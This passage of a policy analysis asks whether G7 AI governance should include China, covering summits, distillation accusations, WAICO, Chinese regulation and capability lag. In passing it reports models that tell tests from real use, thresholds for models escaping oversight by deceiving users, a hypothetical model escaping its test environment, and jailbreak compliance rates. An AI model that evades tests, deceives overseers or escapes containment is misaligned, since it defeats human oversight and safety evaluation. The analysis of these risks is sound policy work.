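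Europe has a further reason to watch the talks. In May Bessent said the United States would put American best practices and values into AI models and then "roll those out to the world". A Fudan University commentary described this as a plan for a template that could influence regulation elsewhere, including in the EU. The commentary reflects a Chinese view of American ambitions, and Bessent was speaking loosely, but the EU has its own AI law and would not welcome standards that Washington and Beijing had already agreed.

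Defenders of the channel can reply that other countries may join what two powers begin. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American consultancy, told the Associated Press that an AI notification mechanism "sets a precedent that other countries may follow". Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, expected no formal agreement before the September summit and did not think one necessary. Trump and Xi only had to "create political space by acknowledging AI poses risks to both countries", she said in ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Other governments could use that space too, because Britain or Japan can more easily propose an incident procedure to China when the American president has already accepted one.

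The Cold War offers some support for this. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in 1963, and France and Britain had their own lines to Moscow within four years. But each line connected only two capitals, so France and Britain had no access to the American one. AI alert arrangements could spread the same way, through separate links between pairs of countries. These would help with incidents that concern only two countries, but much less when a model spreads to twenty in an afternoon.

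Countries that join later would also have to accept definitions of an "incident" that they did not write, much as China would have had to accept the G7's text under Japan's approach in 2023. The allies have a better chance of influencing the terms while the terms are still vague. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and every other G7 country belongs to the G20.

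## Whether China's presence weakens what allies can discuss and agree

Governments that opposed or wanted to delay China's inclusion in AI talks assumed that its presence would have a downside for the other participants. Britain and France assumed that the downside was small or that a careful host could manage it. Both assumptions can be partly checked against three years of meetings and joint research with China.

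### The GovAI workshop

In 2023, after Britain announced its AI safety summit, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, held a small expert workshop on what the summit should try to achieve. No government helped organise it, and participants agreed not to attribute remarks to one another. *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, by Garfinkel and Heim, describes the workshop's ideas but does not present them as a consensus.

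Several participants thought the summit might be the only chance to include China in productive talks. The G7 and the OECD would leave China out by default, and the UN might struggle to make progress. China's AI policy was still unsettled, so its officials might more readily accept principles they had helped to write than ones Western states brought to them later.

One participant disagreed about inviting China. Garfinkel and Heim said that China's presence might make other governments and organisations less keen to attend, increase disagreement among the participants, and stop them from exploring some subjects as freely. They thought side meetings would partly deal with these problems and suggested asking the other likely guests for their views.

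Britain did hold side meetings, but every G7 government attended, despite worries about attendance. The workshop is weak evidence about the other possible drawbacks of including China, because it gathered only a few people to discuss something nobody had yet tried. Critics of the invitation also objected that China might learn something dangerous and that a seat would make its government look respectable, but the write-up leaves out both objections.

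### Leaks from the talks themselves

*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), a study of unofficial talks between Americans and Chinese, distinguishes two kinds of secret that an expert can give away in a conversation about AI safety. The first is how to build more capable systems. For example, some safety techniques make a model easier to steer, which also makes it more useful to its owner. The second is what a country's systems can and cannot do. If an official admits that the AI running part of a power grid is easy to confuse, a rival knows where to attack.

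Guest and Williams still found many subjects with a low risk of either kind of leak, including lessons from regulation, limits that no developer should cross, ways to organise outside audits and how accidents might happen. They set aside the danger that spies would target attendees. Choosing a different agenda would not remove that danger, because an intelligence service can target a delegate's phone whatever the meeting is about.

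*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares four areas of technical work by whether cooperation in each would advance dangerous capabilities worldwide, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets or give a partner the opportunity to do harm.

| Area | Main dangers | Safer ways to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
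| Verification (confirming claims about a system or data centre) | Inspectors learn about hardware and its weaknesses; a partner builds in a hidden way to fake compliance | Check only agreed facts and develop the tools in the open |
| Protocols (written procedures and standards) | States bend standards to favour their own companies; detailed guidance touches on national security | Write down what all sides already know |
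| Infrastructure (shared computers and software) | A partner uses the computers to build harmful systems or plants a backdoor | Share general software for running tests |
| Evaluations (tests of what models can do) | Testers reveal how to get more out of a model, or what they know about cyberattack | Test for bias and false content, or study how reliable tests are |

Bucknall and colleagues judged verification and protocols to be easier areas for rivals to cooperate on, though they did not advise governments to avoid the other two. Their example of a risky evaluation method is the instruction to "think step by step", which greatly improved language models' performance on many tasks. Testers need such methods to find out how much harm a model could do, but developers can also use them to improve the model.

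Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

These ratings are the researchers' reasoned judgements, and a government with secret information might reach different ones. They support keeping China out of the International Network's most sensitive tests but give little reason to keep it out of a summit. They also suggest that incident reporting, which Bessent and Carney have both raised with Beijing, is among the safest subjects to discuss. Countries can agree on what counts as an incident and whom to tell without explaining how their models work.

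Researchers share much of the relevant knowledge across borders without diplomatic help, while governments have cooperated far less. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the most frequent foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety papers, and it kept that position for the rest of the period Bucknall and colleagues examined.

### The accusations of copying

American officials have a more concrete complaint about China taking knowledge from others. They accuse Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, in which a developer puts questions to a powerful model and trains a smaller one on the answers. A Reuters investigation, carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents and found cases of distillation. In one, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's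 o1 model and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for an Alibaba model. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors.

Both companies accused Chinese developers of distillation early in 2026, and the White House did the same in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies alleged that distillation was the core of these companies' strategy and that Moonshot had drawn on 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. They thought the Chinese government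 probably knew about the practice, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). According to CyberScoop, Beijing tacitly encouraged it but did not direct it.

China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and accused Washington of a double standard, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that the ministry had already made the same charge against American companies in July.

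The Reuters review is strong evidence that Chinese developers train on the output of American models, but how much they gain from it is less clear. An American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said it was one of several factors, which also included better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

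The companies that did this copying bought access, spread their requests over many accounts and cloud services, and used proxies to get round geographic restrictions. If the G7 governments had shut China out of every AI meeting since 2023, they would not have stopped any of these requests. Preventing the copying is mostly up to the companies that sell access. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told a US Senate committee that these companies have to balance preventing misuse against making their products easy to use.

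The accusations give other governments some indication of what to expect. If Chinese companies exploit whatever access they can get and Beijing tolerates it, a Chinese tester who learns a useful technique in a joint exercise will probably pass it on, which is a good reason for caution about evaluations. But the United States has not treated copying as a reason to avoid talks. Commerce Department officials raised it with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side said it was open to acting where the conduct amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitment. Less than two weeks after the September advisory, Bessent met He Lifeng in New York to discuss AI.

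### Speaking freely

Delegates may hold back if they expect a rival to take notes, and no one can measure how much they leave unsaid. But the British government published summaries of the eight roundtables held at Bletchley on 1 November 2023, when China was present.

The participants were often blunt. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), those in the roundtable on loss of control raised the possibility of greater restrictions on some frontier development, or even a pause. Another group concluded that the newest models already made it slightly easier for unskilled people to carry out cyberattacks or design biological and chemical weapons. A third described AI's effects on society as an existential threat to democracy and human rights.

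Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired the roundtable on unpredictable advances. Participants saw some benefits in openly released models, but warned that no one can withdraw one that turns out to be dangerous. At the same summit, Wu, the head of China's delegation, called for making AI technologies available to the public "on open source terms", according to an opinion article in the South China Morning Post. A Chinese scientist therefore chaired a discussion of the problems with a policy his own government was promoting.

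These summaries are limited evidence because they don't attribute remarks or list who was in each group. The group that discussed democracy may have had no Chinese member. Delegates could also have said all of this publicly, whereas the workshop participants who worried about candour were probably thinking of more sensitive matters, such as the abilities of unreleased models. Camrose had ruled out discussing technological advances at the summit because Britain would share those only with allies. China's presence may therefore have narrowed the agenda before the summit began, although the allies could still talk without China in separate sessions on the second day.

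Experts from China, the United States and the rest of the G7 all worked on the first full edition of the scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025). China's nominee, Yi Zeng, sat on the advisory panel with an official from the US Department of Commerce. Two professors from Tsinghua University in Beijing were senior advisers, and the Chinese developer Zhipu was among the companies that reviewed the report. The contributors acknowledged in the report that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major".

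The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) contains findings that could embarrass companies and governments. Several developers had added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so testers could miss dangerous abilities. Groups associated with states were using AI in cyber operations. Two Tsinghua professors again served as senior advisers, and China again nominated a panel member. The panel's published list of nominating governments includes every G7 country except the United States.

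Bengio's writers had full discretion over the content, a freedom that diplomats lack. The panel gave only technical feedback, so China's nominee could criticise a sentence but not remove it. The writers also drew on existing research and made no policy recommendations. Their work is good evidence that Chinese experts can help write a frank account of AI risks when no government has a veto, but it provides little evidence about whether security officials would speak openly in front of Chinese counterparts.

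Having China's nominee on the panel also helps because members are to share and promote the findings in their own countries, under the terms in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice.

Chinese and Western researchers have also worked on sensitive subjects in smaller groups. Staff of Fudan University, Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Laboratory co-wrote *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) with Western colleagues, about systems that could carry out AI research with little human help. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a document on safety research, lists someone from Japan's AI Safety Institute as well as people from Tsinghua and Huawei. Japan's caution about China at leaders' meetings apparently does not extend to all scientific contact.

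Allies can also fail to share information when China is not involved. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute before release. According to Chen and Li, who relayed the report in Global Times, some in the British government feared that American companies were going along with Washington's protectionism. Global Times had an interest in publicising a quarrel between allies, but the story came from a British newspaper.

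### Weaker texts

The G7 governments backed three texts on frontier AI within four days in 2023, which makes it easier to compare what they agreed to alongside China with what they agreed to without it. They endorsed the Hiroshima code on 30 October, joined the Bletchley Declaration with China and others on 1 November, and supported the safety testing statement, without China, on 2 November.

| | Bletchley Declaration | Safety testing statement | Hiroshima code |
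|---|---|---|---|
| China took part | Yes | No | No |
| Who should act | Mainly governments | Mainly governments | Developers |
| Testing | "Appropriate evaluation metrics" and tools for testing | Tests before and after release, with a growing role for governments | Internal and independent tests at several stages, especially before release |
| Openness | "Context-appropriate transparency" about developers' plans | Governments plan to share results where this is safe | A public report on every significant new release, including test results |
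| Democracy | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Developers should not undermine "democratic values" |
| Binding | No | No | No |

In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories "resolve" to cooperate and "encourage" others to be open, often with the words "as appropriate". They acknowledge that AI could cause catastrophic harm, deliberately or by accident, which was a notable statement for China and the United States to make together. But the declaration contains no specific changes for developers to make.

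The G7 code would give developers a long list of tasks, including setting up a programme to detect disloyal staff. The G7 governments demanded much less of themselves, promising to propose ways to monitor companies' compliance and leaving each country free to apply the code in its own way.

The testing statement is the best comparison with the declaration because both came from the same summit and concern what governments will do. Leaving China out produced a more specific text but not a firm one, since the UK government and its partners only "plan" to do most of what it describes.

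China was not the only difference between the two groups. Seventeen other countries that joined the declaration also had no part in the testing statement, and any of them might have preferred general wording. The testing statement does not mention democracy either, so China may not be the reason the declaration omits it. Six months later in Seoul, 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement at a meeting that China attended, but China did not sign. Bucknall and colleagues still classed the statement as a declaration of shared intent, with no joint effort to act on it. The drafters may have softened the text in the hope that China would sign, but large groups tend to write this way anyway.

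The evidence therefore gives some support to the objection that China's presence makes texts vaguer, but it does not show how much of the vagueness was due to China. It does not support the idea that agreeing a vague text with China prevents the allies from agreeing a more specific one of their own, since all the governments behind the testing statement had joined the declaration the day before. Partial inclusion worked well here because the British hosts could seek a broad agreement with China and a narrower one without it.

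That solution is harder to use where all members must agree on a single text. Britain will face this problem if it seeks AI standards through the G20 in 2027, because China is a member.

### Lending legitimacy

Some critics would have objected to Britain's invitation to China even if China had learned nothing and every text had come out well. Truss wrote to Sunak that Beijing saw AI "as a means of state control and a tool for national security". A writer for MR Online, a left-wing commentary site, quoted the passage and mocked her for implying that liberal democracies have no interest in controlling people with AI. Air Street Press saw little benefit for democracies in dealing with a hostile government that, in its view, had a history of undermining international bodies.

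China clearly valued its place at Bletchley. The signatories affirmed human rights and recognised that privacy needed protection, but they did not mention state surveillance, so China could sign without changing, or even defending, how it treats its own citizens.

To strengthen the objection, critics would need to show that the seat had a further effect, such as making other governments slower to condemn Chinese surveillance or quicker to buy the equipment. The accounts of the 2023 dispute contain no such evidence. China already sat in the UN Security Council and the G20, so a two-day meeting in England can have added little to its standing. In Britain, the invitation if anything drew attention to China's use of technology for repression, because it prompted Truss to write about it.

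Side meetings do not help with this problem, because a government gains whatever respectability a summit offers as soon as its delegate appears on stage. Hosts have more control over what they concede to get China to attend. Guest and Williams note that American policymakers sometimes complain of having to make concessions to Beijing just to get a dialogue. If a host gives up something of value to bring in a Chinese delegate, that loss counts against the benefits of the talks.

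Inviting Xi to the G7 would have looked more like approval than including Wu at Bletchley did, because the G7 has an unwritten rule that members must be democracies. Two other non-democracies, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, also joined the Bletchley Declaration, but the reported objections from allies concerned only China. This suggests that the allies worried about China's power as a rival at least as much as about how it governs.

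## What China has signed, offered and done

Including China may have drawbacks for the other participants, so the case for it depends partly on what China would contribute. Critics such as Truss doubted that it would take part in good faith. The evidence comes from what China has asked for abroad, which texts it has signed or declined to sign, and what it requires of its own developers.

### China's own position

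Beijing wants all states to have a say in governing AI, above all through the United Nations. According to *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026), China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 acknowledged the UN as the "main channel" for this work. Beijing also insists on national sovereignty. In July 2026 it took a paper on "digital sovereignty" to a UN meeting on cybersecurity, arguing that every country may choose how to develop the technology. *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that the idea was not new, but now had an institution supporting it.

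Before the Bletchley summit, China Daily called it "ludicrous" for a Chinese delegation to attend only to await the decisions of "like-minded" countries. In Global Times' *UK inviting China to AI summit shows Beijing's indispensable significance in global* (2023), Qin An, a Chinese cybersecurity specialist, accused Western governments of following the United States in forming a "small circle" of allies. In the same article, Shen Yi of Fudan University predicted that China could hold a more influential summit of its own.

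The UN suits China, which has a permanent seat on the Security Council and has courted developing countries for years. Kenton Thibaut, a China specialist quoted in Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of the dueling US and Chinese AI action*, described China's steady work to build coalitions that vote with it. But the G7 suits Japan for similar reasons, and neither government's argument is wrong just because it serves that government's interests.

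China has not applied its principle of open membership strictly. It accepted an invitation to the Bletchley summit that most countries did not receive, and it has held bilateral talks with Washington. It seems to object mainly to small groups that exclude it.

The sovereignty principle is a bigger obstacle to a shared framework. Any serious rule on frontier models would eventually require outsiders to check whether a country's developers were following it, and a government that claims the right to choose its own path can refuse those checks. China has made exceptions before. To join the Financial Action Task Force, it let foreign assessors examine its anti-money-laundering controls. The Trump administration would also have to make an exception, since it rejects global rules for American companies.

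### The Seoul summit and other texts

China signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, but The Independent reported that it declined to sign the ministers' statement at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. *The AI Seoul Summit*, by the American think tank CSIS, says South Korea and Britain had used the same invitation list as at Bletchley.

The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) was more specific than the Bletchley Declaration. Its signatories agreed to work on thresholds for the level of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk without precautions. Examples included a model that could help people acquire chemical or biological weapons and one that could escape human oversight by deceiving its users. The countries also promised to cooperate on safety testing guidelines, according to the UK government's *New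 commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*.

Beijing's reason for not signing is unclear. It may have objected to the thresholds, though a state-backed Chinese laboratory published its own a year later. It may have resented the format. At Bletchley, China signed before the like-minded leaders met without it, whereas in Seoul the leaders had already adopted their declaration when the Chinese delegate met the ministers. China also still lacked a safety institute to take part in the testing work. Its refusal does not prove bad faith, but it does show that including China in talks does not guarantee that it will sign the outcome.

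According to DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use*, about 60 countries, including China, endorsed a modest "call to action" on military AI in The Hague in 2023. China then declined to endorse a more practical text in Seoul in September 2024. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said the Hague meeting had been about shared understanding and the Seoul meeting was moving "more towards action".

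These cases fit the complaint that China signs general texts and avoids specific ones. The 2025 Paris statement, which China signed, was also general. Still, two refusals are a small sample, and both texts China refused were non-binding.

China and the G7 countries have accepted each other's AI resolutions at the UN. In March 2024, the General Assembly adopted a US-led resolution on safe and trustworthy AI that China co-sponsored. That summer it adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on AI and development. Both passed by consensus, so no G7 government voted against the Chinese one. Neither resolution sets rules for frontier models.

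### From the action plan to WAICO

Premier Li Qiang presented China's action plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after the White House published its own. The Chinese plan's thirteen points covered subjects such as infrastructure, data, sustainable development and safety. Just Security's *The AI Action Plans*, a comparison of the two documents, found the Chinese one vaguer about risk. It called for timely risk assessments and "targeted prevention and response measures", while the American plan named particular dangers and the agencies that would test for them. Still, coverage of frontier risks in Chinese policy documents had slowly begun to increase from a low starting point.

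Li also proposed WAICO. For almost a year, no country formally announced that it would join, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), a Reuters report. In May 2026, Basu judged that developing countries had still not backed China's new institutions, even though many used Chinese AI products.

The 29 founding members signed the agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026) lists deputy prime ministers from Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan among those who signed. Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam followed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives Signing the* (2026). By mid-August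 there were 38 members. China was the first to ratify the agreement, its foreign ministry announced on 9 November, according to the Xinhua report *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026).

No G7 country signed in July. SESEC, a European standards liaison project in China, lists 37 members in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, and none is a G7 country or an EU member state. It lists Belarus, Georgia and Serbia as the European members and counts Russia under Asia.

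Some members also belong to groups that the United States or its allies lead. Kenya, for example, is in the International Network, and Kazakhstan is in Pax Silica. These governments evidently do not think they have to pick a side. Stanciuc reported in August that Washington was drafting a letter to tell 35 countries that they had to pick a side.

WAICO has a council that makes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out. The council can set up working groups and admit non-members as observers, so a G7 government could attend without joining. SESEC's summary of the organisation's work gives three priorities:

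- It will help countries build AI skills through training, joint research and technical cooperation.
- It will match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and encourage them to develop open-source systems together.
- It will support the UN's development goals and its work on AI governance.

The founding agreement also mentions safety and reducing risks. But the priorities do not include testing frontier models or reporting dangerous incidents, which matter most to the G7 governments' safety officials. A working group could take them up later.

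Many governments want the capacity-building that WAICO offers. Tanner and colleagues report that more than 1,500 written submissions were made before the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026, and that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first. Xi promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). The Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026) lists 102 countries and international organisations at the July 2026 WAIC conference. Just over 40 attended the year before, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes "World AI Cooperation Organization" at WAIC 2025* (2025).

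At another meeting that month, a UN summit in Geneva, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating AI models. This offer was closer to the G7's concerns, but its value to frontier safety would depend on whether the partners tested for dangerous abilities or only for general performance. Tanner and colleagues mention the initiative only briefly.

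Beijing says the UN should lead, but WAICO is an independent body outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres did not seem to object. He attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). "Every nation needs a seat at the table," he told the conference. Xinhua, as China's state news agency, had an obvious interest in printing that, but the UN does apply this principle to everyone.

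### Frontier risks at home

Chinese regulation of AI is strictest about the content of models' output. Before a company can offer a model to the public, regulators check that its answers conform to "core socialist values", and models refuse to answer questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square crackdown. This censorship is a reason for democracies to be wary of Chinese standards. It also shows that Beijing can make developers pass a test before release, which most G7 governments have never tried. China could use the same process to check whether a model helps people make weapons.

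In September 2025 a Chinese national standards committee published a second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework warns that people could lose control of advanced AI, that models could spread knowledge useful for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that open release could make misuse easier. It is guidance that companies are not legally required to follow. An amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for stronger monitoring of AI risks but sets no threshold at which a developer must stop.

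China also has a body that it presents as its counterpart to the AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which appeared in February 2025 around the time of the Paris summit. It brings together existing institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, called its emergence a "pivotal moment" for China's governance of frontier AI, but expected domestic challenges and geopolitical tensions to test it. CnAISDA gives foreign testers a point of contact, but it is unclear whether it can obtain an unreleased model from Alibaba or Moonshot, as Britain's institute has done with some American developers.

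Chinese companies have made promises too. The sixteen AI companies that made safety commitments at the Seoul summit included at least one from China (China Daily, 2024). The Chinese signatory was Zhipu, now called Z.ai. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed a domestic set of commitments. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, and be more open about the results.

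Chinese companies have been slower to publish safety policies. Companies that made the Seoul commitments were supposed to explain which AI abilities they would consider too dangerous and how they would respond to them. In December 2025 METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such policies, none of them Chinese. The nearest Chinese equivalent is a framework that the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published in July 2025. It sets "red lines" for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that copy themselves. The laboratory then tested Chinese and foreign models and found that none had crossed a red line, though some had passed the lower warning levels.

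DeepSeek published safety tests of its R1 model in Nature in September 2025, about eight months after releasing the model. This was more than many developers disclose, but it came too late to influence the decision to release. Later that month, the American government's testing centre reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards), compared with 8 percent for the American models. The testers worked for a rival government, but bias is unlikely to explain all of such a large gap.

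In August 2026 Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the Central European Institute of Asian Studies, wrote in the institute's publication *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* that some leading Chinese models were easier to jailbreak than comparable Western ones. Weak safeguards are also a problem in Western models, though to a lesser degree. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, gave safety grades in the D range to leading Chinese developers and to Meta and xAI.

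China therefore has people who can test frontier models, officials who take the risks seriously enough to write them down, and a state able to enforce rules. But there is no publicly known case of its government delaying a strong model because of the model's dangerous abilities. G7 governments have few such cases either, though Trump's order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 came close to being one.

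### Influence, chips or safety

Sceptics think China mainly wants influence over developing countries. INSS (2026), an Israeli think tank, links WAICO to China's efforts to spread cheap open models and infrastructure across the Global South. Basu expects Beijing to use the organisation to settle positions among its members and then take them to the UN as a bloc. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group, told CEIAS that WAICO can succeed without replacing existing forums. In his view, if it trains officials and convenes governments for long enough, Chinese practice, including state control of information, will come to look normal.

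Influence is the best supported of China's suspected motives, because China has openly put money and diplomatic effort into training, infrastructure and open models. But WAICO's members are not simply accepting Chinese leadership. Basu himself thought developing countries were unlikely to adopt Beijing's views wholesale, since they want help from several powers. Kenya's and Kazakhstan's double memberships support his view.

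China also wants relief from American export controls, which it portrays as an attempt to preserve technological dominance. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* presents WAICO as the open alternative. Language about sharing AI with all countries is useful to a government that cannot buy the best chips. But China agreed to the September 2026 dialogue with Washington even though the negotiators had left chip controls out. It would have had little reason to accept if it were interested only in chips.

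There is less evidence that China is stalling. Long negotiations would help it catch up only if they slowed American developers, and the Trump administration has refused to let any negotiation do that. Beijing could still use talks to delay limits on its own companies. Just Security's comparison suggests it would not be alone in delaying, since the Chinese and American governments both seemed to believe they could deal with the risks after securing a competitive advantage.

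On the favourable reading, China wants AI to be safer and its benefits to be shared more fairly, and has offered the world an institution when few others would. Briefly's *China is leading the world on AI governance* (2025) quotes a Nature editorial that called the proposed organisation, WAICO, "in all countries' interests" and urged governments to join. Blablová was more cautious. She saw WAICO as a way to group projects that China was already running with individual countries, but thought it could make AI safer if it encouraged rigorous testing of Chinese models.

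China has selfish reasons to want AI to be safe. Its cities run on the same kinds of software as everyone else's, and its own models have begun to misbehave, as Moonshot's did in 2026. Wanting foreign hospitals and banks to build on its models also gives China a reason to make them reliable. The desire for influence can therefore improve safety, except where safety would require holding back a popular model.

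That point may come soon, because open release is central to China's strategy. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told CEIAS that Xi's government hopes to make open-weight models the global default. She also noted that giving models away leaves Chinese developers with little profit, and unprofitable companies have less to spend on safety tests. If a Chinese laboratory found that its newest model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, Beijing could stop the company from publishing the weights. That would sacrifice some influence for safety, and the sceptics would have to explain why Beijing did it. If Beijing allowed the release instead, its warnings about biological weapons would seem insincere.

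How China acts after an accident would be nearly as informative. It could use the new channel to tell the United States that a Chinese model had escaped its test environment, before American companies found out. WAICO could publish unflattering test results for Chinese models and let Kenyan or Brazilian experts check them. Observers would learn much less from training courses and free software, because China would offer them whichever reading is correct.

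China refused the Seoul statement after the summit's hosts had admitted it to half the meeting, so it may have objected to the text or to being partly excluded. G7 governments could learn which by having a future host give Chinese officials a full part in drafting thresholds for dangerous models. If China still declined to sign, it could no longer attribute its refusal to being left out.

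## Whether a framework without China could contain frontier risks

A G7 framework without China would be roughly the divided arrangement that Camrose called unsafe in 2023, though it might still be better than waiting. How well it worked would depend mainly on how soon Chinese developers could build whatever the members had agreed to hold back, and on whether the members could later bring China in.

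### China's share of computing power and models

According to Global Issues' *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026), the UN scientific panel estimates that the United States hosts about 75 percent of the computing power in public and private AI clusters, and China about 15 percent. The estimate counts each cluster by location, so a data centre in Malaysia counts as Malaysian even if a Chinese company rents it. It also leaves out clusters that their owners keep secret. Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that trade data suggest smugglers moved about $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. Chinese developers can probably use somewhat more than 15 percent of the computing power, but still far less than their American rivals.

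American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13, according to a summary of the panel's report by the law firm Marks & Clerk. China's share was about a third. American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, according to UN News (2026). An agreement that included the United States but not China would therefore cover most of the frontier, and nearly all of the rest would be in China.

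### How many months China is behind

A lag in months is more useful for this question than a difference in test scores because it estimates how long a Chinese developer needs to match what an American model can already do. Caixin Global (2026) described the 2.7 percent gap in Stanford University's AI Index as near parity, but developers may need months to close even a gap that small.

Researchers measure the lag in several ways. Epoch AI, an American research group, combines many tests into one index, on which every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, runs its own tests and keeps some private so that developers cannot train on the answers, as it did for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only skills useful for cyberattack and defence. Raschka's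 *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the days that open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores.

| Models compared with the American or closed-weight frontier | Date of estimate | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese models since 2023 | December 2025 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About 8 months | CAISI |
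| Best open-weight models since January 2026 | May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.2, all skills | July 2026 | About 6 months | CAISI |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.2, cyber skills | July 2026 | About 4 months | CAISI |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.3, cyber skills | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |

The 2026 estimates of how far Chinese models lag range from three to eight months, partly because the tests differ. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI found GLM-5.2 12 percentage points behind Opus 4.8 on a public test of fixing software. It was 19 points behind on a private test of rewriting programs in another language. Developers can prepare for public tests, knowingly or not, so the shortest estimates may understate the lag.

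The lag also varies by skill. Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the visible part of websites and apps) when it came out in July, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, the British and American testing institutes found it far behind at cyberattacks in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2, released a month earlier, fell far short of completing it on average.

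None of these estimates covers the ability to design biological weapons. They also compare only released models, and an American developer may finish a model months before releasing it. China's lag behind the best unreleased models is therefore longer, which matters for an agreement to hold models back.

### Why open-weight release matters

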